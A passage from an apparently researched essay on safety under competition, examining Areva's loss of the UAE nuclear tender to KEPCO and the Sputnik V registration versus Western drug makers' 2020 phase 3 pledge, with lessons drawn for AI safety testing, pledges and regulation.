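| $16 billion | $36.4 billion | 102% above the Korean |
| 30% per kilowatt | $25.8 billion | 43% above the Korean |

According to a leaked cable, US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *UAE AWARDS NUCLEAR TENDER TO KEPCO* (2009), an Emirati official told American diplomats that GE and Hitachi's price per unit of electricity was 82% above KEPCO's. GE and Hitachi's bid was reportedly the most expensive of the three, which fits a French price 43% above the Korean one much better than one 102% above it, although the cost of electricity also includes running the plant. At a 43% premium, French reactors of the same capacity would have cost about $9 billion more than the Korean ones.

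KEPCO could charge less partly because Korea had kept building reactors while many other countries had stopped. Berthélemy and Lévêque think KEPCO also gave up most or all of its profit to win a first export order, under pressure from its government. The company fixed most of the price in advance (92% according to the cable, about 80% according to Berthélemy and Lévêque), so it would bear most of any cost overrun. Korea's state-run export bank pledged a $10 billion loan, and the government agreed to send special forces to train Emirati soldiers.

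The private group would not take the same risks. According to the cable, GE and Hitachi's contractors each added an allowance for unexpected costs, and the group left all the risk with the buyer. The group seems to have lost because it could not match a state-backed competitor's terms, regardless of its safety standards.

### What the French reactor added

In a meltdown, nuclear fuel melts and can break through the steel vessel around it, as the French regulator ASNR explains. A concrete building called the containment is then the main barrier between the radioactive material and the outside world. The EPR's containment has two walls, while the APR1400's has one. The EPR also has a core catcher under its vessel, a heat-resistant structure on which melted fuel can spread out and cool. WISE International's *European Pressurized Reactors* says the EPR has four sets of safety systems, each able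 to cool the reactor alone.

KEPCO argued that its simpler reactor could prevent or contain a meltdown without this equipment. If the APR1400 overheats, four nozzles automatically supply water to the core, so a blockage in the main pipe does not stop the cooling, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi power plant will have higher safety standards*. Operators can also flood the space around the vessel to cool it from outside. The reactor was developed from an American design that the US regulator had certified in 1997.

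The EPR's designers wanted to reduce the probability of a meltdown from one in a million per reactor per year, the level claimed for existing French plants, to one in ten million (Global Chance). Over 60 years, four reactors would run for 240 reactor-years, so the improvement would lower the chance of a meltdown by about 0.02 percentage points. If a meltdown cost $500 billion, an invented figure, this would save about $110 million on average, far less than the extra $9 billion.

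This result depends on the designers' probabilities being right. Reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had already melted down within about 14,000 reactor-years worldwide, although both were older designs. If the true probabilities were a hundred times higher, the average saving would be about $11 billion and the EPR would have been worth its price. The calculation leaves out the benefit of the core catcher once fuel has melted, and the APR1400's improvements on older plants. It also counts damage to neighbouring countries, which a buyer might ignore.

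### Areva's complaint

Areva told the buyer, ENEC, that KEPCO's technology was unsafe, and French officials said KEPCO's APR1400 was not a third-generation reactor. An Emirati official answered that ENEC had reviewed the design, materials, construction and operation of all three bids, and was satisfied with the APR1400's containment and its resistance to an aircraft crash. GE officials thought questioning nuclear safety would hurt every supplier. A company that advertises its safety may make customers doubt the whole industry, which gives even a careful supplier a reason to keep quiet about safety.

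Anne Lauvergeon, Areva's chief executive, repeated the complaint before a French parliamentary committee in December 2010 and said a bid at the Korean price would have been unreasonable (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2010)). She also argued against selling older, less safe designs to countries new to nuclear power, because their staff and regulators have the least experience. This argument suited Areva, but inexperience is a good reason for a buyer to want more protection built into the reactor.

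Her claim about the Korean reactor's generation is weaker. ENEC's *Safety and the APR-1400* classes it as third-generation, and the US regulator certified the APR1400 itself in 2019. Areva was right that its reactor had more protection, but regulators did not agree that the cheaper one was unsafe.

The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 revived the dispute. Korea's president, Lee Myung-bak, praised the safety of Korean reactors while in the UAE for the groundbreaking ceremony (The National's *South Korea president tours UAE nuclear sites*). KEPCO said its reactors' multiple safety features would prevent the same problems (The Korea Times, 2011). Lauvergeon told French television that "low-cost nuclear reactors are not the future" (Electricity Forum's *Nuclear industry faces trillion-dollar question*), but the UAE kept its order.

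### The French review

In June 2010 François Roussely, a former head of the French state-controlled electricity company EDF, completed a review for the government, *Avenir de la filière française du nucléaire civil*. He blamed the defeat mainly on poor organisation (Roussely, 2010). EDF had first refused to join the bid and entered only near the end, although the UAE wanted it to operate the reactors. Roussely recommended that EDF normally lead future projects, which favoured his old company.

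He also called the EPR's complexity a "handicap" that made the reactor harder and more expensive to build. He attributed the complexity partly to the reactor's size, containment, core catcher and duplicate safety systems. The experts he consulted unanimously opposed selling cheaper, less safe reactors, and he wanted Areva and EDF to simplify the EPR without reducing its safety.

But Roussely also wrote that safety requirements could not keep growing indefinitely, and that the state should not surrender its authority to an independent regulator. Losing the sale had thus added to the pressure on safety regulation in France. The French regulator still disclosed a fault in 2015 in the steel of the reactor vessel at Flamanville, where EDF was building an EPR.

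### Licensing and forged certificates

Berthélemy and Lévêque point out that the UAE created its nuclear regulator less than three months before the contract, too late to influence the choice of reactor. But the country required the reactors to withstand the impact of a large airliner, so their containment and auxiliary buildings have thicker walls than in the original design, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The containment wall is 15 cm thicker than at Shin Kori 3 and 4, the Korean reactors that served as the model.

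A well-designed reactor can still have substandard parts. In November 2012 Korea shut down two reactors after finding that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of components. In May 2013 the Korean regulator found that suppliers had also forged test documents for safety-related control cables, and it ordered more reactors to shut down. Workers had to replace cables at Shin Kori 3, which received its operating licence only in October 2015 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Design Description and Comparison of Design Differences*). Some of the forgeries were for parts delivered years before the UAE contract, so KEPCO's low bid cannot have caused them all.

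Areva had a similar problem. A 2016 audit found irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files at its Creusot forge, some of them decades old. Lauvergeon had told the committee in 2010 that she had complete confidence in the forge. Comparing the two designs in 2009 would not have revealed either company's problem.

The four Emirati reactors joined the grid between 2020 and 2024 and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*. KEPCO had planned to start the first in 2017. Thomas (2025), in *Correspondence from Professor Steve Thomas*, told a British parliamentary committee that the project had substantial delays and cost overruns.

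### Why Areva needed a rescue

Areva lost €4.8 billion in 2014. The French state later put €4.5 billion into the group, and EDF took over most of its reactor business at the end of 2017. Areva had missed out on a large order in the UAE, but its greatest losses came from contracts it had won and investments it had made.

In 2003 Areva agreed to build an EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland for a fixed price of about €3 billion. The reactor was due to open in 2009 but began regular operation only in 2023, and Areva bore much of the extra cost. Areva also lost heavily on uranium mines it had bought in 2007. The cost of EDF's EPR at Flamanville also rose, from a planned €3 billion to €13.2 billion by the end of 2022, according to XM's *France's EDF faces fresh setback after losing Czech nuclear bid*.

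Safety equipment explains only part of these overruns. Berthélemy and Lévêque collected forecasts of construction costs from around 2010, before interest:

| Reactor | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| APR1400 in Korea | $1,550 |
| CPR1000, a Chinese design, in China | $1,760 |
| AP1000, a Westinghouse design, in China | $2,300 |
| EPR in China | $2,310 |
| EPR in France | $3,860 |

The EPR, a French design, was expected to cost 40% less in China than in France, so local wages, recent building experience and project management probably mattered more than the core catcher. Within China, the EPR cost about 31% more than the CPR1000, and safety equipment can explain only some of that difference. The EPR also cost about the same as the AP1000, which has no core catcher. But these were forecasts, and the figure for the EPR in China relies on a statement by Lauvergeon.

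Some delays did come from safety regulation. In 2009 the Finnish and French regulators objected to one of the EPR's systems after construction had begun, which delayed both projects. Thomas notes that Britain's regulator dealt with the same issue before construction began. Areva and EDF might have avoided much of the delay by finishing the design first.

Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after large overruns in the United States on its AP1000, a reactor that the head of the Finnish regulator had said was unacceptable in Finland because it lacked a core catcher (Thomas). A supplier that promises a fixed price for an unfamiliar design can therefore fail with or without the extra equipment. Areva chose to make such a promise for the EPR, even though the design's complexity made it riskier.

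### Paying for the minimum

The Emirati buyer treated safety largely as a standard that each bid had to meet. It required walls that could withstand an airliner and paid for them, but did without a second containment wall and a core catcher. Price was one of several reasons for its choice. The cable records serious concern about Areva's delays in Finland and France, and Park and Chevalier's *The winning strategy of the late-comer* (2010) also credits Korea's faster construction and its leadership.

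In Finland, the regulator required a core catcher, so a rival could not undercut Areva by leaving one out. KEPCO has since designed a European version of the APR1400 that includes one. A stricter rule can therefore make an expensive extra a cost for every supplier. The UAE had no such rule, so Areva had to persuade the customer to pay for protection against an accident that both suppliers described as extremely unlikely.

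State finance helped both the cheaper supplier and the one with more safety equipment. Korea's support made a low bid possible, while French support kept Areva's reactor business operating after losses that could have put a private company out of business. Neither government gave the buyer money specifically for choosing more protection. General support for the suppliers did not reduce the EPR's disadvantage, though a subsidy tied to its core catcher and second wall might have.

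The UAE was a single buyer with a year to study three bids, and much of the damage from an accident would have fallen on its own territory. Most AI customers have neither the time nor the expertise for such a review, and it is unclear how much they will pay for safety. A model may also harm people outside the customer's country.

As with aircraft, the reactor needed a regulator's approval, because the plant's operator could not load fuel without a licence. Areva lost to a reactor that regulators accepted, but in countries without compulsory testing, a careful AI developer could lose to a competitor whose model no regulator would have approved.

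A large AI developer could bear the cost of safety more easily than a reactor supplier. The supplier has to build a second wall and a core catcher for every reactor it sells, while the developer can spread the cost of one safety technique across millions of users. However, safeguards that check every answer still add to the cost of each use.

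## Sputnik V and the drug makers' pledge of 2020

In August 2020 Russia registered Sputnik V, a COVID-19 vaccine from a state-backed developer, before a large trial had shown whether it prevented the disease. Four weeks later nine private Western drug companies promised not to seek approval for their own vaccines without results from such a trial. Sputnik V nevertheless appears to have worked. The companies gave up little by making their promise, because an American regulator wanted the same evidence and all their main rivals in that market were waiting too.

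### What each trial phase tests

In phase 1, researchers give a vaccine to a few dozen healthy volunteers, look for harmful reactions and compare doses. In phase 2, they give it to more people, often several hundred, and measure the immune response, such as antibody levels in the blood. Neither phase is large enough to show whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. In phase 3, researchers randomly give tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group catch the disease.

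A large trial also reveals rarer side effects. If none of n volunteers has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 4% for the 76 people in Sputnik V's early trials and about 1 in 5,500 for the 16,427 who received it in phase 3. Even phase 3 can miss very rare reactions. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one or two people in 100,000, and doctors noticed only after millions had received it.

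A vaccine with good early results can still perform poorly in later trials. The German company CureVac's vaccine had encouraging antibody results but prevented only 48% of cases in its phase 3 trial. CureVac withdrew it from review by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in October 2021, according to EMA's *Withdrawn applications and products*.

### Registration before the large trial

The Gamaleya Institute, which developed Sputnik V, belongs to Russia's Health Ministry. The Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, helped pay for the vaccine and marketed it abroad. On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that the ministry had registered the vaccine, which meant it had approved its own institute's product.

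Meduza (2020) reported that the institute had given the vaccine to only two groups of 38 people and had published no results, while Moderna, Pfizer and several others had already begun phase 3. The day before, an association of organisations that run international trials in Russia had asked for more tests first, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Presses on With Coronavirus Vaccine Registration Despite Safety Concerns* (2020).

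Russia had an argument for hurrying. Thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 worldwide every day, and other countries also grant conditional approval to urgent medicines. The registration certificate limited early use to a small number of people in vulnerable groups, such as medical staff.

But Russia gained little time by registering its vaccine early. It began mass vaccination on 5 December, only three days before Britain, which had waited for Pfizer's phase 3 results. Registration was more useful for publicity and sales. Within days there were reports of advance orders for a billion doses, according to *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19*.

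### The promise to wait

On 8 September the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published their pledge. They promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", as Dyer reported in *Covid-19*. The study also had to meet the requirements of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

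President Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November. The FDA had damaged its credibility by authorising the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients and later reversing the decision. The drug makers pledged to wait for enough evidence before applying, but RAPS's *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence* noted that they could still apply before their phase 3 trials had finished. Pfizer and Moderna did so, using results from trials that were still following their volunteers.

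None of the nine broke the promise. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had planned to check their results after 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19. After discussions with the FDA, they decided to wait for at least 62 cases, and by the time of the analysis they had 94. They announced the result on 9 November, six days after the election, and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had enough safety data.

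### Why the pledge held

The companies knew what the FDA would require, because it had published a standard for COVID-19 vaccines in June 2020. A vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and the lower end of the statistical margin of error should be above 30%. In October, the FDA added that companies seeking emergency authorisation should follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The White House had delayed this guidance for about two weeks. An application with only phase 2 results would probably have failed.

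The pledge still went slightly beyond the rules, because the FDA had some discretion over emergency authorisations. Fierce Biotech's *COVID-19 vaccine CEOs vow to wait for phase 3 data* pointed out that a company could have applied with weaker evidence and perhaps succeeded. If no company applied early, political pressure on the FDA could not produce an early authorisation.

The companies also had other products to protect. Together they had developed more than 70 vaccines, according to the Miami Herald. A harmful COVID-19 vaccine from Merck might also have made parents refuse its measles vaccine. Moderna, BioNTech and Novavax had not yet brought a vaccine to market, but a failure could have discredited the technology their businesses depended on. Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less, since the US government had protected COVID-19 vaccine makers from most claims.

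Political pressure also gave the companies a reason to be cautious in public. Many Americans would have distrusted a vaccine that appeared just before the election. KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* relayed a report linking the pledge to broad mistrust of the FDA and the Trump administration. By making the promise together, the companies could reassure people without any of them appearing to attack the president alone.

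Perhaps most importantly, waiting did not give a competitor an opening. Fierce Biotech noted that the nine companies were working on all the major vaccines expected in the United States over the following nine months, and Sputnik V could not take American customers without FDA approval. A company could also come second and still sell its vaccine, because governments wanted more doses than any one company could make. Moderna received its American authorisation a week after Pfizer and sold $17.7 billion of vaccine in 2021.

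In the terms Askell and colleagues use, each company lost little by cooperating and could gain little by cheating. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what the companies would have done if a rival in the same market had applied early and succeeded.

### Did Sputnik V work?

The phase 3 trial began enrolling volunteers on 7 September 2020, nearly four weeks after registration. On 11 November, two days after Pfizer's announcement, the developers said that Sputnik V was 92% effective, a figure based on just 20 cases of COVID-19. Vlassov (2021) drew attention to the timing in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race*.

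Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and efficacy of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based ... vaccine*, published fuller results in February. A vaccine's efficacy is

efficacy = 1 − (share of vaccinated group who fall ill / share of placebo group who fall ill)

In the vaccinated group, 16 of 14,964 people (0.11%) caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 (1.26%) in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of about 92%. Serious health problems were about equally common in both groups, and the trial's independent monitors confirmed that the vaccine had not caused any of them.

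Other scientists doubted the data. *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V* (Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues, 2021) reported totals that did not add up and an unexplained change to the trial's main measure ten days after enrolment began. The investigators would share their data only after the trial ended, and only with the approval of several bodies, including a "security department". They replied that the inconsistencies were typing errors, since corrected, and that regulators had all the necessary data.

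The results for different age groups were also suspiciously alike, with efficacy between 90.0% and 92.7% in all five. Even if the vaccine worked equally well at every age, results this uniform would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Bucci and colleagues ran 18 other tests and found no other major abnormality. If the 19 tests were independent, at least one would give a result this unlikely about 7% of the time, which makes the finding less striking. But it concerned the trial's main result, and a later simulation study led by Kyle Sheldrick put the chance of such uniformity below 1 in 1,000, according to Chemistry World.

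Evidence from outside Russia is more reassuring. In Hungary, Sputnik V was 85–91% effective against infection in people over 55 and more than 95% effective against death, according to research summarised in *Early Effectiveness of Four SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19 among Adults*. In Argentina, a single dose prevented about 79% of symptomatic cases among people aged 60 to 79. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines* (Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues, 2022) compared the vaccines used in Hungary, including Sputnik V, and found that all six protected people well at first but less well later.

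These studies did not assign vaccines at random, so differences between the people who received them may have affected the results. But they used data from countries that had not developed the vaccine. Sputnik V probably worked well, even if the Russian trial's exact figures are unreliable.

This does not justify the decision of August 2020. The ministry had antibody results from 76 people, and CureVac's failure shows how little early results can prove. A government that approves vaccines on such evidence may be lucky, but it will sometimes give millions of people a vaccine that barely works.

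### Stalled reviews abroad

| | Sputnik V | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 began | 7 September 2020 | 27 July 2020 | 27 July 2020 |
| First approval or authorisation | 11 August 2020 (Russia) | 2 December 2020 (Britain) | 18 December 2020 (United States) |
| Published efficacy | 91.6% | 95% | 94.1% |
| COVID-19 cases behind that figure | 78 | 170 | 196 |
| EU approval | None | 21 December 2020 | 6 January 2021 |
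| World Health Organization listing | None by August 2023 | 31 December 2020 | 30 April 2021 |

An emergency listing by the World Health Organization (WHO) helps countries without a strong regulator decide which vaccines to accept. A listing for Sputnik V could also have let Covax, the international vaccine-sharing programme, buy it. WHO suspended its assessment in 2021 because of unfinished "legal procedures", according to The Moscow Times' *WHO Set to Restart Sputnik Covid Vaccine Analysis*. It resumed the assessment that November but had not reached a decision by August 2023 (WHO (2023)).

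The EMA began a review on 4 March 2021. A year later the agency still lacked data, and WHO officials had found that manufacturing did not meet the required standards, according to *Replicating Viral Vector-Based Vaccines for COVID-19*. Neither body had concluded that the vaccine did not work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the reviews harder to complete, and Western governments imposed sanctions on the Russian fund that sold the vaccine.

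A trial tests particular batches, so its results may not apply to doses manufactured differently. Slovakia's regulator said in April 2021 that the doses it had received differed from the vaccine described in the published trial, and that the producers had not supplied about 80% of the data it needed. A laboratory in Hungary later found samples satisfactory.

In May 2021 WHO listed a vaccine from Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned company, so state ownership alone did not rule a vaccine out. Supplying the missing documents and meeting the manufacturing standards would probably have helped Sputnik V more than a change of owner.

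About 70 countries approved Sputnik V without waiting for the WHO or EMA, yet by April 2022 less than 2.5% of vaccinated people worldwide had received a dose of it. Mistrust was one reason, and another was a shortage of doses, which skipping phase 3 had not solved. *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* found that many countries received a small fraction of their orders because production was slower than expected.

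### How the United States paid for speed

The US government also spent heavily on vaccines, but its money let companies run trials and build factories at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial and a factory each take six months, the factory costs $400 million, and the vaccine has a 50% chance of success. Building the factory during the trial instead of after it cuts the total time from a year to six months, but gives the company a 50% chance of wasting $400 million, an average loss of $200 million. A government that covers this loss can save six months without skipping a test.

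Moderna and Pfizer made different agreements with the American government. In April and July 2020 the government promised Moderna up to $955 million to develop its vaccine, including the cost of the phase 3 trial. On 11 August, the day Russia registered Sputnik V, the American government agreed to pay Moderna up to $1.525 billion more for 100 million doses. Pfizer accepted no American development money. It agreed in July to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

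| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US development funding | Up to $955 million | None |
| First order of 100 million doses | Up to $1.525 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Price per dose in that order | Up to $15.25 | $19.50 |
| Who would have lost most if the vaccine had failed | US government | Pfizer and BioNTech |

Including development funding, Moderna's first 100 million doses cost the U.S. government up to $24.80 each, and part of that money paid for a trial that might have failed. Moderna, which had about $60 million in revenue in 2019, would have struggled to pay for such a trial and large-scale production on its own. Pfizer could afford the risk and mainly needed a guaranteed buyer. Its partner BioNTech was also promised up to €375 million by the German government.

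A company that is paid for an order only after authorisation has a reason to finish quickly but no reason to skip a test the regulator requires. The Russian government also provided money and demand, but its health ministry did not require a large trial before registration. The effect of state support on safety depended on the conditions attached.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

In most markets, AI developers do not need a regulator's approval, so a joint pledge would have to cover nearly every developer that could take the signatories' customers, including foreign ones with open-weight models. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it later withdrew, bound only Anthropic.

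Delay may also hurt AI developers more than it hurt Moderna. A vaccine that arrived a week late was still in enormous demand, while an AI model can fall behind its rivals within months. Even so, a leading developer might keep most of its customers through a short delay.

Like most AI users, vaccine recipients could not judge the safety of the product themselves, so they relied on trials and regulators. But a phase 3 trial for AI would be hard to design. Researchers can count how many people catch COVID-19, but they cannot wait for AI catastrophes to happen. If a model handled 30,000 test requests without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 dangerous answers in a billion requests. That estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, although criminals deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. Developers would need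 to release a model in stages and keep monitoring it, as regulators do with vaccines.

A government could still use advance purchases by promising to buy AI services from any developer whose model passed independent safety tests, and by paying for the tests of small developers that could not afford them. An order the size of Pfizer's would equal only about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so it would probably influence smaller firms more. The government would also need a standard as clear as the FDA's 50% threshold, and no such standard yet exists for catastrophic risks from AI.
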